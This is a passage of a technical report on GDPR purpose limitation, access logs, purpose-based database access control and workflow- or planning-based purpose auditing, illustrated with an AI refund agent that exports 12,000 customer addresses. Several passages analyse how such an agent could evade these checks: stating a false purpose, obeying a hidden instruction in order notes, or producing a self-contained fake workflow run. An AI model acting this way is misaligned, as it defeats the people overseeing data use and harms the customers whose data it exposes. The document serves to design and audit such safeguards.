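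Meta's purpose, personalised advertising, was easy enough to understand. The Court limited how much data Meta could use for that purpose, but did not require Meta to word it more narrowly. A reviewer of an agent's actions therefore needs to see how much data the agent used, as well as whether its stated purpose was true and clear.

None of these three judgments rejected a purpose because its wording was too vague. The Working Party's list of bad examples is therefore still the most direct guidance on wording, though it has less authority than a Court ruling would.

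### What people can learn from access logs

Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to see the data an organisation holds about them and to learn the purposes of the processing. According to recital 63, this right is meant to let them "be aware of, and verify, the lawfulness of the processing". In *Pankki S* (2023), the CJEU applied the right to logs.

J.M. was an employee and customer of the Finnish bank Pankki S. In 2014 J.M. learned that colleagues had looked at J.M.'s customer data several times in the last two months of 2013. In May 2018, after being dismissed by the bank, J.M. asked it for the names of the people who had looked at the data, the exact dates and the purposes. The bank refused to give the names. It explained that it had been looking into a possible conflict of interest involving another customer, and that each employee concerned had given the bank's internal auditors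 a statement of their reasons.

J.M. argued that nobody could check whether the consultations were lawful without knowing who had carried them out. As Bird & Bird's *CJEU subject access case* reports, the Court accepted that the log's information about who had looked was also J.M.'s personal data, but the right of access did not automatically extend to it. According to Mondaq's *EU Court of Justice on the Right of Access for Data Subjects*, a person has a right to the dates and purposes of consultations, but Article 15 creates no such right to the identity of the employees who carried them out under the employer's authority. The Court made an exception for cases where the person cannot effectively exercise their rights without the names, though even then the employees' own rights must be taken into account.

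The judgment attaches purpose to each consultation of the data rather than to the activity as a whole, and an agent acts at that same level. It does not require the organisation to record the purpose at the time. Pankki S could ask its staff afterwards, and they could answer from memory. An agent may keep no memory of a session once it ends, and a model questioned later would probably give a plausible answer whether or not it was correct. A shop that wants to answer such requests honestly would do better to record the purpose when the agent acts.

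In the refund example, the answer might be awkward. All 12,000 customers in the export could ask the shop when and why its agent had retrieved their address, and the honest reply to 11,999 of them would be that the shop was refunding $18 to someone else.

### Broad purposes and weak enforcement

Several legal scholars doubt that purpose limitation works. In *The Trouble with European Data Protection Law* (2014), Koops argued that the law rests on mistaken assumptions, including that it can give individuals control over their data and that a single set of rules should cover almost all processing. Koops thought that stretching the law so far would leave it with little connection to practice. In *Privacy for the Homo Digitalis* (2016), Moerel and Prins proposed dropping purpose limitation as a separate test and asking at each stage whether the controller has a legitimate interest in using the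 data. They argued that companies now often discover the value of data only after collecting them, so the original purpose is a poor guide to whether a later use is acceptable.

The cases above partly support the critics. The regulator learned of Digi's forgotten database only because someone broke into it, and organised campaigners brought the complaints against Google. A company that writes a vague purpose into its privacy notice can reasonably expect that nobody will challenge it for years. But this is partly a failure of enforcement, which replacing the test would not fix. A regulator too busy to check whether a purpose is specific would also lack the time to weigh legitimate interests, which is a less definite question.

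In *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021), Finck and Biega argued that organisations can apply both principles even in systems that personalise content or profile users, although computer scientists still have to work out how to measure compliance and practitioners lack concrete guidelines. One approach is to tie the purpose to something measurable. In *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization* (2020), Biega, Potash and colleagues tested how much of each user's data a recommendation system needed to make suggestions about as good as with all of it. The system could often manage with much less data, but quality fell more for some users than for others.

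The method works because performance on "recommend films this user will like" can be scored. Many of an agent's tasks are even easier to score. A refund, for example, either reaches the right customer or does not, so an engineer could test which data the agent needs to send it correctly. Such a test would be much harder for "resolve customer request", and impossible for "improve the customer's experience" until somebody decided what counts as an improvement.

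### Agents and shifting purposes

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. In January 2026, its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warned in *Data protection and privacy risks* that organisations could set purposes too broadly in order to cover everything an agent might do. The ICO wants organisations to specify a purpose for each stage of processing, including the data an agent collects while it runs. It also says they should not let an agent have information "just because it might be useful in the future".

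The regulator expects purposes to shift as agents become more capable. An agent might seek out new personal information without the person's knowledge, or reuse data that the organisation collected for something else. It might also infer sensitive facts, such as a person's state of health, while working on an unrelated task. The organisation may not have chosen or noticed any of these uses.

The GDPR's compatibility test assumes that a controller recognises a new purpose and then stops to compare it with the old one. Agents complicate this because they can move from one purpose to another between two tool calls. Recording a purpose for each call would at least give the organisation a point at which to make the comparison, if the agent's stated purpose changes when its behaviour does.

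The ICO says that agents are not legal entities and that organisations remain responsible for how they use personal information. The purpose in law is therefore the one the shop has decided on, not the one the agent states. If the agent writes "compile a list for a marketing campaign", the shop cannot treat this as a new, properly specified purpose. The entry is a sign that the agent has strayed from the purpose the shop specified.

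The regulator also discusses how organisations might notice such drift. An agent may have to keep readable, verifiable and accurate records of its decisions, and a separate monitoring system or agent may have to read the logs and intervene. The regulator acknowledges that organisations may be unable to monitor a growing number of agents effectively. Some agents exist only for a single short task, and staff who experiment with agents may start new kinds of processing before the data protection officer, who oversees compliance, knows about them.

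### Privacy risks of the log itself

After *Pankki S*, a log of who looked at someone's data and when can itself be personal data about that person. A log of reasons is likely to reveal more. Suppose a customer writes to a shop that she has left her husband and wants the refund sent to her new address. The shop's AI agent might record its purpose as "avoid sending payment to the home she shared with her husband". This reason is specific and helpful, but it puts a private fact into a file that auditors, engineers and perhaps an outside monitoring company can read.

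Records of an agent's actions also contain data about the people who instruct it. The shop's manager might not mind a record of one refund, but a year of instructions, with their times and wording, would show how quickly the manager works and what mistakes they make. The AEPD lists profiling of an agent's users and excessive data retention among the threats from otherwise authorised processing. Its suggested measures include traceability, but also pseudonymising users, setting strict retention periods and leaving some of what goes into an agent's memory unlogged.

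These aims conflict, and *Digi* shows how a careless compromise could go wrong. A log that stores each call's full output would hold a second copy of the 12,000 addresses. The shop would need a purpose for that copy and would have to delete it when the purpose ended. Possible later review would not be a much better purpose than "future research".

A shop can reduce the problem by replacing some of the data in its log with a description of that data. For the export, a reviewer needs the name of the tool, the number of records and the stated purpose, but not the addresses. The agent could choose its reason from a menu if the menu is precise enough, and write free text only in unusual cases. The shop could let fewer people read the free text than the rest of the log.

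Deletion is harder in a tamper-evident log because removing an entry breaks the chain of digests. One solution is to store the text of each purpose separately and put only its digest in the chain. The shop can then delete the text on schedule, and the remaining entry still shows that a purpose was recorded and when. The shop should compute each digest from the text and a random value, and delete that value along with the text. Otherwise, someone could recover a short text by trying likely reasons until one matched the digest.

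How long to keep the records is a matter of judgement. The AI Act will require providers to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly data protection law, say otherwise. For a refund agent, the period in which customers can dispute a payment would be a sensible starting point.

### Three wordings for the refund agent

The table applies the Working Party's test to three ways of stating the refund agent's purpose.

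| Stated purpose | Specific enough for the GDPR | Effect on the address export |
|---|---|---|
| "Improve the customer's experience" | Almost certainly not | Excludes nothing |
| "Handle complaints and refunds on customers' orders" | Probably, for a small shop | Allows address checks, so the objection has to come from data minimisation |
| "Refund $18 on order 4417, as the manager instructed" | Yes, and more specific than the law normally requires | Leaves no reason to touch other customers' data |

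The first wording is nearly identical to one of the opinion's examples of a vague purpose. The second resembles the purpose that passed without objection in *Digi*, and a shop could put it in its privacy notice and Article 30 record with some confidence. Only the third would help a reviewer find the export quickly, but no shop could write it in advance because it depends on an instruction given after the customer placed the order.

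A shop could therefore use the second wording as its legal purpose, record the third for each task, and link the two. The reviewer could then check whether the refund falls within the shop's stated purposes and whether the export falls within the purpose of the refund.

If the shop's address tool can return only the full list, the agent might not have planned badly, but the shop would still have little excuse. It chose the tool, and Article 25 of the GDPR requires controllers to build data minimisation into their systems.

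## Purpose-based access control in databases

Database researchers have tried to build purpose limitation into software since the early 2000s. In purpose-based access control, the database stores the purposes for which a company may use each piece of data, and every query has a purpose. The database withholds the data if the query's purpose does not fit the stored ones, whereas a written record of purposes under the GDPR does not by itself block any use of the data.

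### Hippocratic databases

The idea goes back to IBM researchers Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues (2002), who named their proposal in *Hippocratic Databases* after the oath in which doctors promise to keep patients' secrets. They sketched a design but did not build it. In their example, an online bookseller has two customers. Alice lets the shop use her data only for her purchase, while Bob also lets it use his for registration and book recommendations.

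Each customer's record lists the purposes that customer accepted. For each purpose and type of data, one table lists who outside the company may receive the data and how long the company keeps it, and another lists the staff and programs that may use it. Whoever sends a query tags it with a purpose, such as "recommendations".

Before running a query, the database checks that the user may use the tagged purpose and that the purpose covers the columns requested. While the query runs, the database hides the records of people who did not agree to that purpose, so a recommendations query would return Bob's books but not Alice's. Afterwards, it compares the results with past queries from the same user for the same purpose.

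Agrawal and colleagues illustrate the final comparison using the example of Mallory, a dishonest customer service employee. Mallory asks for credit card numbers under the purpose "purchase", and the database refuses because only the program that charges cards may use them. Mallory then asks for the email addresses of all registered customers. This query passes both access checks because customer service regularly uses email addresses to answer questions about orders. The final comparison flags it because customer service normally looks up only customers with unfulfilled orders and reads fewer than 1,000 records a day.

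Mallory's theft and the refund agent's export both had an allowed purpose but involved far too much data. The purpose tag helps catch them only by identifying which past queries the database should compare them with. Mallory could stay under the daily limit by spreading the theft over two weeks, although queries about completed orders would still look odd. A newly installed agent would have no past queries to compare.

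The IBM researchers also suggested giving customers a log of every access to their data, including the query used. If even a few customers asked why the shop had read their email address long after their last purchase, its privacy officer would know to search the audit trail. Under *Pankki S*, people in the EU can now get the dates and purposes of such accesses, but only if they request them.

### The purpose tree and the compliance rule

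Byun, Bertino and Li made purpose a formal part of access control in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems* (2004). They extended the model to more complex data in *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection* (2005).

The model arranges purposes in a tree, with the most general at the top and more specific ones beneath. For any purpose *p*, Descendants(*p*) is the set containing *p* and all purposes below it, and Ancestors(*p*) is the set containing *p* and all purposes above it.

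Every piece of data has an intended purpose, which is a pair ⟨AIP, PIP⟩. AIP is the set of allowed purposes and PIP is the set of prohibited ones. The database expands both sets:

- AIP↓ contains the descendants of every purpose in AIP.
- PIP↕ contains the descendants and the ancestors of every purpose in PIP.

The access purpose, AP, is the purpose of the query. It complies if and only if

AP ∈ AIP↓ and AP ∉ PIP↕.

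Permission therefore extends only to narrower purposes, while a prohibition extends to both narrower and broader ones and overrides any permission. If a company prohibits third-party marketing, for example, the database also refuses a query whose stated purpose is "marketing", because that could include third-party marketing. The company could express the same policy as a longer list of allowed purposes, but Byun and colleagues kept prohibitions because some policies are naturally stated that way, such as a ban on using data about children under 13 for marketing.

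A small tree for the shop in the refund example might look like this:

- General purpose
  - Service
    - Refunds
    - Complaints
  - Marketing
    - Campaigns

Suppose the shop labels all its customers' addresses ⟨{Service}, {Marketing}⟩. AIP↓ is then {Service, Refunds, Complaints}, and PIP↕ is {Marketing, Campaigns, General purpose}.

| Access | Access purpose | In AIP↓ | In PIP↕ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
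| Read the address of the customer on order 4417 | Refunds | Yes | No | Allowed |
| Read the same address for a mailing | Campaigns | No | Yes | Refused |
| Export all 12,000 addresses | Refunds | Yes | No | Allowed |

The export passes only because the shop stated the intended purpose too broadly. Suppose the shop keeps the addresses of customers with no refund pending solely in case they complain. The accurate label for those addresses is ⟨{Complaints}, {Marketing}⟩, which denies access for "Refunds", so the agent would receive only the addresses of customers awaiting a refund. But the shop would have to change a label every time a refund opened or closed, so it might use "Service" instead.

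An agent gains no extra access by stating a vaguer purpose. If a query for "Service" can access a piece of data, queries for "Refunds" and "Complaints" can too, because permission for a purpose covers the narrower purposes under it, and a prohibition on either one would also have blocked "Service". The same holds for any tree of purposes. A query with no stated purpose counts as "General purpose", which the shop's label does not allow.

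This protection depends on each purpose having only one parent. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Purpose-Based Access Policy on Provenance and Data Algebra*, prefer a graph in which a purpose can have several parents, because they think it is closer to how purposes relate. Suppose the shop placed "Customer survey" beneath both "Service" and "Marketing" but kept the original compliance rule. The database would refuse "Customer survey" because it is a form of marketing, but would accept "Service". An agent conducting a survey could therefore get the addresses by stating the broader purpose. Byun and colleagues had considered such a graph but chose a tree because a purpose with two parents would be ambiguous.

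### Rewriting queries to hide data

A label can cover a whole table, a column, a row or a single cell. Cell labels let each customer make separate choices about an address and a phone number, but they take the most space. In their 2005 model, Byun and colleagues also distinguish strong labels from weak ones. Labels on smaller units can override weak labels but not strong ones. The shop could use a strong label to ban marketing across its whole customer file and let individual customers restrict other uses.

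To apply the labels, the database rewrites each query before running it. The agent might send:

`SELECT address FROM customer FOR refunds`

With cell labels, the database would run something like:

`SELECT address FROM customer WHERE Comp_Check(refunds, address_aip, address_pip)`

The added condition filters out every row whose address label does not permit refunds. If a label covers a whole table or column, the database can check it once and reject the query outright.

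The check takes very little computation. The database gives each purpose one position in a string of bits. In the shop's tree, read from top to bottom and left to right, "Refunds" is 000100 and "Campaigns" is 000001. The allowed set under "Service" is 010110, and the prohibited set under "Marketing" is 101001. An access complies if its purpose's code has a 1 in the same position as a 1 in the allowed string and none in the same position as a 1 in the prohibited string. An access for "Refunds" therefore complies, but one for "Campaigns" doesn't, because the prohibited string also has a 1 in the last position.

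The database must check a query's purpose against the columns used in its conditions as well as the columns it returns. Byun and colleagues give the example of a query for the names of customers who earn more than 100,000, where the purpose permits the use of names but not incomes. If the database checked only the name column, the list would reveal who earns more than that amount.

Their method drops a row if any cell the query uses is prohibited. *Limiting Disclosure in Hippocratic Databases* (LeFevre, Agrawal and colleagues, 2004) instead replaces prohibited cells with "null", the database's marker for a missing value. If a hospital patient lets charities have their email address but not their phone number, a charity's query returns the patient's row with the phone number blank.

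Both methods can mislead whoever reads the result. LeFevre and colleagues acknowledge that an average will cover only the visible values, and that a program might take a blank phone number to mean the patient has no phone. An AI agent could make the same mistake and tell the shop's manager that a customer has no address on file. To trace the error, a reviewer would need the log to include both the original query and the rewritten one.

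### What the checks cost

Byun and colleagues tested their 2004 design on a 2.66 GHz Intel computer with 1 GB of memory, running Windows XP and an Oracle 10g database. They generated artificial tables, most with 100,000 rows. They set every label to permit every purpose, so the checks removed no rows and any extra time came from the labels and the checks. They ran each query ten times and emptied the database's caches before each run. They rewrote the queries by hand because they had not yet implemented the program to do it.

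Finer labels made queries slower. The overhead of row labels did not depend on how many columns a query used, but the overhead of cell labels grew with each additional column, up to the seven tested. Increasing the number of purposes in the tree from 5 to 14 made no substantial difference. The overhead grew with the number of rows, up to a million, but fell sharply when the database computed the check results in advance and stored them in an index. This method requires a separate index for each possible access purpose.

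The labels also take up space. If a row has *n* columns and occupies *t* bytes, and each set of purposes takes *l* bytes, cell labels increase the table's size by a fraction of 2*nl*/*t*. With 14 purposes, *l* is about 2 bytes, so a row with seven columns and 200 bytes of data would grow by 14 percent. In the test with the smallest rows, the labels doubled the table's size and queries slowed considerably. Byun and colleagues consider this an extreme case, because personal records usually contain much more data than their labels.

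LeFevre and colleagues tested their method on larger tables, of up to 15 million records, in IBM's DB2 database on a computer with two 1.8 GHz processors and 2 GB of memory. The overhead was small even in the worst case, where every person had consented and there was no data to withhold, as long as the database stored people's choices in the same table as their data. When only 1 or 10 percent had consented, the rewritten queries ran considerably faster than the originals because the database could skip most of the records.

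Speed is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle, especially on modern computers. Keeping accurate labels for thousands of customers would be more work. Neither group measured how much more, or tested whether the purposes attached to queries were true.

### How the database learns the access purpose

The compliance rule takes the access purpose as given. If the database receives the wrong purpose, it will apply the rule correctly and release data it should have withheld.

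In their 2004 design, Byun and colleagues ask users to state a purpose with each query, which they admit requires complete trust in the users. The refund agent could write "FOR refunds" on any query, and an order's notes could contain a hidden instruction to do so.

**Roles.** The 2005 version adds a check on who may state which purpose. An administrator authorises a purpose for a role, such as membership of the email marketing team, and can add conditions. In one example, members of that team may state the purpose "Service-Updates" only if their job includes sending such updates and the time is between 9 am and 5 pm. *A conditional purpose-based access control model with dynamic roles* (Kabir, Wang and Bertino, 2011) adds conditions to the intended purposes as well, so that a company can allow a use only in certain circumstances.

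A user's role rules out some false claims of purpose, but one role often covers several purposes. *Enforcing Purpose of Use via Workflows* (Jafari, Safavi-Naini and Sheppard, 2009) gives the example of a physician who, in the same role, reads a patient's file once for treatment and again for research. Similarly, an AI agent in a customer service role could not claim to be running a campaign, but it could falsely claim to be handling a complaint.

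LeFevre and colleagues infer a query's purpose from the application that sends it, so existing programs don't have to change. Byun and colleagues had considered registering a purpose for each program, but warned that this would not work for complex programs that use data for several purposes. An AI agent is usually that kind of program. The shop could avoid this problem by giving the agent a separate tool for each purpose, such as one that looks up an address only for a refund.

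Byun and colleagues also suggested inferring the purpose from context. If someone in the shipping department uses a particular application to look up a customer's address during business hours, the purpose is probably shipping. This inference is reasonable for routine work, but an employee looking up a former partner's address could produce the same evidence.

**Workflows.** Jafari and colleagues take the purpose of an access from the workflow it belongs to. A workflow is a set of tasks in a fixed order, such as reception, examination and prescription in a hospital. A policy officer designs the workflows and assigns each a purpose. Whoever starts a workflow names the staff who will carry out its tasks and the data they will use. The prototype then checks every access the workflow might involve and refuses to start it if any of them would break the policy, even one that might never happen.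 The alternative, checking each task as it begins, would suit an AI agent better because nobody knows all the agent's steps in advance.

All these methods require the shop to trust someone, and each can be abused in its own way.

| Source of the access purpose | Whom or what the shop has to trust | How to game it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's declaration | The agent | State any purpose that passes |
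| A declaration checked against a role | The administrator who assigns roles, and the agent within its role | State a different purpose that the role permits |
| The application | The developers who limit it to one purpose | Use the application for something else |
| The context | The assumption that routine circumstances mean a routine purpose | Make an improper request look routine |
| The workflow | The officer who designs it and whoever starts it | Start an unnecessary refund to see an address |

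Of these, the workflow seems the most promising for agents, provided that the agent cannot start one itself. The manager's instruction could start a refund workflow, and the harness could attach the workflow's purpose to every query without input from the model, so the agent could not choose a purpose that suits it. The shop would still have to trust the harness, which Dai and colleagues showed can falsify a record.

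Even this would not stop the export if the purpose were simply "refunds". Jafari and colleagues describe the same problem with a customer, Alice, who gives a bookshop her address for delivering goods. Alice presumably means the delivery of her own book, not of anybody's goods, but they write that neither their model nor any earlier one they knew of captured the difference. They suggest capturing it by tying the address to one particular run of the delivery workflow, but they left this for future work. In the refund example, this would mean tying one customer's address to the refund on order 4417. A query from that refund for the other 11,999 addresses would then fail, whatever purpose the agent gave.

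The database could also limit how much detail an agent receives. *The Privacy Policy Permission Model* (Majedi and Barker, 2021) defines a purpose as an ordered set of tasks, each of which uses one type of data. Each task has a function that reduces the data to the precision the task needs, for example by returning an age group instead of an exact age. The refund agent was checking whether a customer had moved, so a function could return yes or no without showing it any address.

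None of these methods shows what happens after the database releases the data. An agent may start a genuine refund, read the right address and then never make the payment. Detecting this requires checking whether the agent's later actions served the purpose.

### Purpose in policy languages

Several languages for writing such rules have included purpose. One of the earliest was IBM's Enterprise Privacy Authorization Language, or EPAL. Ashley, Hada and colleagues (2003) submitted its specification, *Enterprise Privacy Authorization Language (EPAL 1.2)*, to the World Wide Web Consortium, which published it without endorsing it.

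An EPAL rule allows or denies an action by a category of user on a category of data for a purpose. It can also include conditions and obligations, which Byun and colleagues' basic model lacks. In one example, the sales department may store a customer's record for order processing if the customer is over 13, and the company must delete the record after three years. The software applies only the first rule that fits, so an administrator can make an exception by placing it above the general rule.

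Ashley and colleagues also describe using EPAL only for auditing. The software checks live requests against the policy and logs its decisions without blocking anything. A shop could run a new agent this way for a few weeks to see which of its queries the policy would have blocked. However, the application that sends the request supplies the access purpose, and EPAL cannot verify it.

The same gap appears in XACML, a widely used language for access rules from the standards body OASIS. The *XACML v3.0 Privacy Policy Profile Version 1.0* (2015) defines one field for the purpose of collecting the data and another for the purpose of the request. It includes a sample rule that denies access unless the two match. The collection purpose can be a pattern instead of a fixed term, so an administrator could enter one that matches everything.

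An earlier version of the sample rule did not work. In a message to the OASIS mailing list titled *Broken Rule in Privacy Policy Profile*, a reader explained that the rule passed sets of purposes to a function that accepts only single values. The rule was also written to permit access when the purposes matched, although its description said it would deny access when they did not. A match should be necessary for access but not enough to grant it. OASIS corrected the rule in the 2015 version and made it optional. Software can now conform to the profile by using either of the two fields, so a conforming system might record purposes and never compare them.

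Van Binsbergen, Steketee and colleagues in Amsterdam (2025) have since tried to bring more of the law into these systems. In *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control*, they point out that technical authorisation and legal permission can differ. A database might release an address although the law forbids that use, or withhold one although the law allows it. Their system uses a program that reasons from rules about the GDPR, concentrating on purpose limitation and the lawfulness of processing.

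Privacy experts have to give the program the facts and judgements of each case, such as the legal basis for the processing and whether the company has told people its purpose. The program then uses these and the general rules to try to construct an argument that a particular use of data is lawful. If it succeeds, it generates an authorisation that an access control system, such as one based on XACML, can enforce. If it fails, the experts have to reconsider their analysis.

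The system records the experts' judgements and can cancel them periodically to force a review. This gives an auditor more to examine than a matching pair of labels. If the shop's privacy officer had decided that refunds justified access to the full customer list, the record would show who decided this and which legal basis they relied on. The officer would have to defend the decision and could not blame the agent for choosing the wrong purpose.

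## Testing after the fact whether actions served a purpose

Purpose-based access control ends once the database has released the data. Usage control systems keep checking while someone uses the data, for instance to stop a recipient from passing them on, but van Binsbergen and colleagues point out that these systems do not consider purpose. Organisations therefore depend on auditors, who read the log afterwards and judge whether people did what they said they were doing. Auditors working by hand can check only a sample. *Purpose Control* (Petković, Prandi and Zannone, 2011) gives the example of Geneva University Hospitals, where staff open more than 20,000 patient records a day.

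Researchers have found two ways to do this audit by calculation. Petković and colleagues compare the log with the organisation's set procedure for achieving the purpose, while Tschantz, Datta and Wing compare it with the best available plan for doing so.

### Replaying a log against a workflow

Petković and colleagues, like Jafari and colleagues, define a purpose by its workflow, but they use the workflow to check what happened rather than to decide on access in advance. A hospital draws its treatment workflow as a flowchart, and a program translates it into a formal language. The program can then work out which tasks may come next at any point.

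Each log entry gives the user, their role, the action, the record, the time and whether the action succeeded. It also names a task in the workflow and a case, which is one run of the workflow, such as one patient's treatment.

A workflow with a loop can have infinitely many possible runs, so the program can't look the log up in a list of them. Instead, it goes through the entries for one case in order and keeps track of every position in the workflow that fits the entries so far:

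- If the entry belongs to a task already under way, the position stays the same.
- If the entry starts a task that may come next, the program moves to that task.
- If the entry records a failure, the program follows the workflow's path for that failure, if there is one.
- If no position fits the entry, the program reports an infringement.

The example log has 16 entries for case HT-1, the treatment of a patient called Jane.

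| Entries | What happened | Result of the replay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | John, a general practitioner, reads Jane's record | Fits, because treatment starts with this task |
| 2–3 | John starts a diagnosis and cancels it | Follows the failure path back to the examination |
| 4–5 | John reads the record again and refers Jane to a cardiologist | Fits, because John may either diagnose or refer |
| 6–7 | Bob, the cardiologist, examines Jane and orders a scan | Fits two positions: a scan alone, or a scan with lab tests still to come |
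| 8–10 | Charlie, a radiologist, checks the record for risks, takes the scan and files it | Fits both positions |
| 11–12 | Bob reads the results and makes a diagnosis | Fits only a scan alone, because Bob would have had to wait for lab results |
| 13–16 | John reads the findings, records a diagnosis, prescribes treatment and discharges Jane | Fits, and the workflow is complete |

Bob was also recruiting patients for a clinical trial. If he had given the trial as his purpose, the system would have returned only patients who had agreed to let the hospital use their data for research, and Jane had not. He therefore claimed to be treating her and read her record under a new case, HT-11. The access check allowed this because cardiologists may read records for treatment. The replay rejects HT-11 at its first entry because a treatment case cannot begin with the cardiologist.

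The program would not have rejected HT-11 merely for being incomplete, because it treats a case with steps still to come as unfinished unless the hospital has set a time limit for it. Petković and colleagues prove that the program always finishes and gives the right answer, provided every loop in the workflow contains at least one step that appears in the log.

Bob could have tried to hide the improper access by faking a whole treatment, but he would have needed help from a general practitioner because the workflow assigns tasks to different roles. He could also have filed the access under Jane's real case, but this would have worked only while one of his own tasks was open.

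The first of these protections is weaker for an AI agent. If the shop's refund agent reads the order, checks the address and makes the payment, it can produce a perfect refund run on its own. The shop would need at least one step outside the agent's control, such as the manager's instruction.

Whether the address export passes the replay depends on how the log describes it. Suppose the refund workflow is "read order, check address, pay". The replay fails if the log lists the export as its own task, but succeeds if the log lists it under "check address", because the program accepts any action within an open task. Petković and colleagues chose this rule to keep workflows short and readable. They rely on a separate access check to catch improper actions, but the export would pass that check too.

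Some steps, such as a phone call between two doctors about a patient, never reach the log, and in an emergency a doctor may have good reason to depart from the workflow. Petković and colleagues proposed measuring how serious each departure is, so that auditors could start with the worst. Alizadeh, Lu and colleagues (2017) later classified departures by the intended purpose of the data and the context of their use. They report that, in controlled experiments and on real event data, their method accurately identified departures in both the order of tasks and the use of data. An auditor of agents would want to detect both, since the export is a misuse of data during an otherwise normal refund.

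### Whether the purpose can still be achieved

*A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (De Masellis, Ghidini and Ranise, 2015) also defines purposes as workflows, but its program checks each request as it arrives. It determines whether the person may do the task with the data for the given purpose, and whether that purpose can still be achieved.

In one example, a company finds jobs for students. An employee interviews the student, the company collects the student's work history, somebody searches for suitable jobs, and the interviewer proposes them. To keep the process unbiased, the interviewer may not also do the search. If only one employee has the rights needed for these tasks, nobody else can do the search, so an interview by that employee could never lead to a job. The program therefore refuses the employee's first request, before the employee has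 seen any data, even though the employee may hold the interview and the student has agreed to release the data.

Later requests can usually still change whether the policy is satisfied. The program distinguishes four situations: the requests so far satisfy the policy whatever happens next, they satisfy it now but might not later, they don't satisfy it yet but still could, or they can no longer satisfy it. It refuses a request only in the last situation. To check for that situation, it has to search for a way to assign people to the remaining tasks, and the time this takes can grow exponentially with the size of the workflow and the number of staffing rules.

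Suppose the shop had withdrawn the refund agent's permission to make payments that morning. The agent would have no reason to read order 4417 for a refund, because it could no longer complete the refund. An ordinary access check would not detect this, because the agent would still be allowed to read the order for that purpose.

The address export is a different problem, because the refund is still possible after it. The program would refuse the export only if the refund workflow had no task for exporting an address. An agent also may not intend to achieve a purpose that it still could. For example, an agent that reads an address and never makes the payment would pass both checks when it reads the address.

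### Purpose as part of a plan

The person who draws a workflow has already decided which actions serve the purpose. *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2012) seeks a definition to guide this decision, and argues that an action is for a purpose if and only if it is part of a plan for achieving that purpose as well as possible. A doctor who orders a test to reach a diagnosis has ordered it for treatment, even if the test fails.

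Many earlier methods seemed to assume instead that an action is for a purpose if it furthers that purpose. To find out which idea is closer to ordinary usage, Tschantz and colleagues surveyed workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They received 207 completed questionnaires and excluded 20 people who got two or more factual questions about the survey's stories wrong, which left 187.

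Everyone read four versions of a story about a hospital that shares patients' records with outside specialists only for treatment. In each version, a case worker shares a record solely to treat the patient or solely to cut the hospital's costs, and the specialist's treatment either succeeds or fails.

| Case worker's goal | Treatment | Said the case worker obeyed the policy | Said the sharing was for treatment |
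|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the patient | Succeeded | 97% | 99% |
| Treat the patient | Failed | 95% | 98% |
| Cut costs | Succeeded | 24% | 23% |
| Cut costs | Failed | 17% | 20% |

The goal made a very large difference and the outcome made a small one. If people thought an action's purpose was whatever it furthered, the second row would have been low and the third high.

The survey has some weaknesses. The stories stated the case worker's goal outright, which may have prompted people to think about plans. All four stories used the same policy and setting. Auditors are rarely told the goal, so the survey supports the definition more than any method of applying it.

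Some people in the minority reasoned that sharing the record was for treatment because a case worker who did want to treat the patient would have done the same. An auditor can test this weaker standard from a log, and the algorithm of Tschantz and colleagues in effect does so.

### Scoring a plan

To calculate whether an action belongs to a good plan, Tschantz and colleagues use a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of planning when outcomes are uncertain. It has five parts:

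- states, the situations that can arise, such as "the doctor has a clear X-ray"
- actions, the things the planner can do
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of reaching each next state *s*′ after taking action *a* in state *s*, written *t*(*s*, *a*, *s*′)
- rewards, which measure how much an action in a given state contributes to the purpose, written *r*(*s*, *a*)
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

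A plan chooses one action for each state. Let *V*(*s*) be the best expected total reward that any plan can achieve from state *s*. The value of taking action *a* now and planning as well as possible afterwards is

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *t*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) *V*(*s*′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states. An action is optimal if *Q*(*s*, *a*) = *V*(*s*).

In the main example, a hospital doctor takes an X-ray and sends it to a private practice that the doctor owns. The doctor says this was for treatment, but the practice also profits. In the model, a diagnosis is worth 12. The doctor has a 90 percent chance of making the diagnosis from the X-ray alone. Otherwise the practice has to analyse it, and succeeds 80 percent of the time.

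If γ is 0.9 and the X-ray is clear, diagnosing at once is worth 12. Sending the X-ray away first delays the diagnosis by a step, so it is worth only 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 and cannot be part of the best plan for treatment. If the X-ray is unclear, sending it is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64 and is the best option, even though it might fail.

An action is **redundant** if the doctor could leave it out and achieve the purpose just as well. Testing for redundancy is less strict than asking whether the action was necessary. If either a specialist's opinion or an MRI scan would be enough for the diagnosis, neither is necessary, but whichever one the doctor chooses still serves that purpose.

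Discounting excludes redundant actions that delay a reward, but not those that come after the last reward. A doctor would lose no reward in the model by sending the X-ray away after all chance of a diagnosis had passed. Tschantz and colleagues therefore add an action called "stop", which has no reward and ends the plan. The planner should take any other action only if it has a positive value.

### The auditing algorithm

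The auditor builds a model of the task, with rewards for the purpose under test, and gives the algorithm the model and the log. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It checks that the log is possible under the model. Every state and action must exist, each state must be reachable from the one before, and the planner must take the same action whenever it returns to the same state.
2. It calculates *V*(*s*) for every state.
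3. It rejects the log if *Q*(*s*, *a*) < *V*(*s*) for any logged action, because a better action was available.
4. It rejects the log if *Q*(*s*, *a*) ≤ 0 for any logged action other than stopping, because that action was redundant.
5. If it finds none of these problems, the result is inconclusive.

A rejection means that nobody planning for this purpose alone, under this model, would have acted this way. If the rule allows only treatment, the doctor has broken it. Other rules, such as Yahoo's promise not to use the content of emails for marketing, forbid a purpose. For these, a rejection shows that the company complied, because the logged actions could not have been for marketing.

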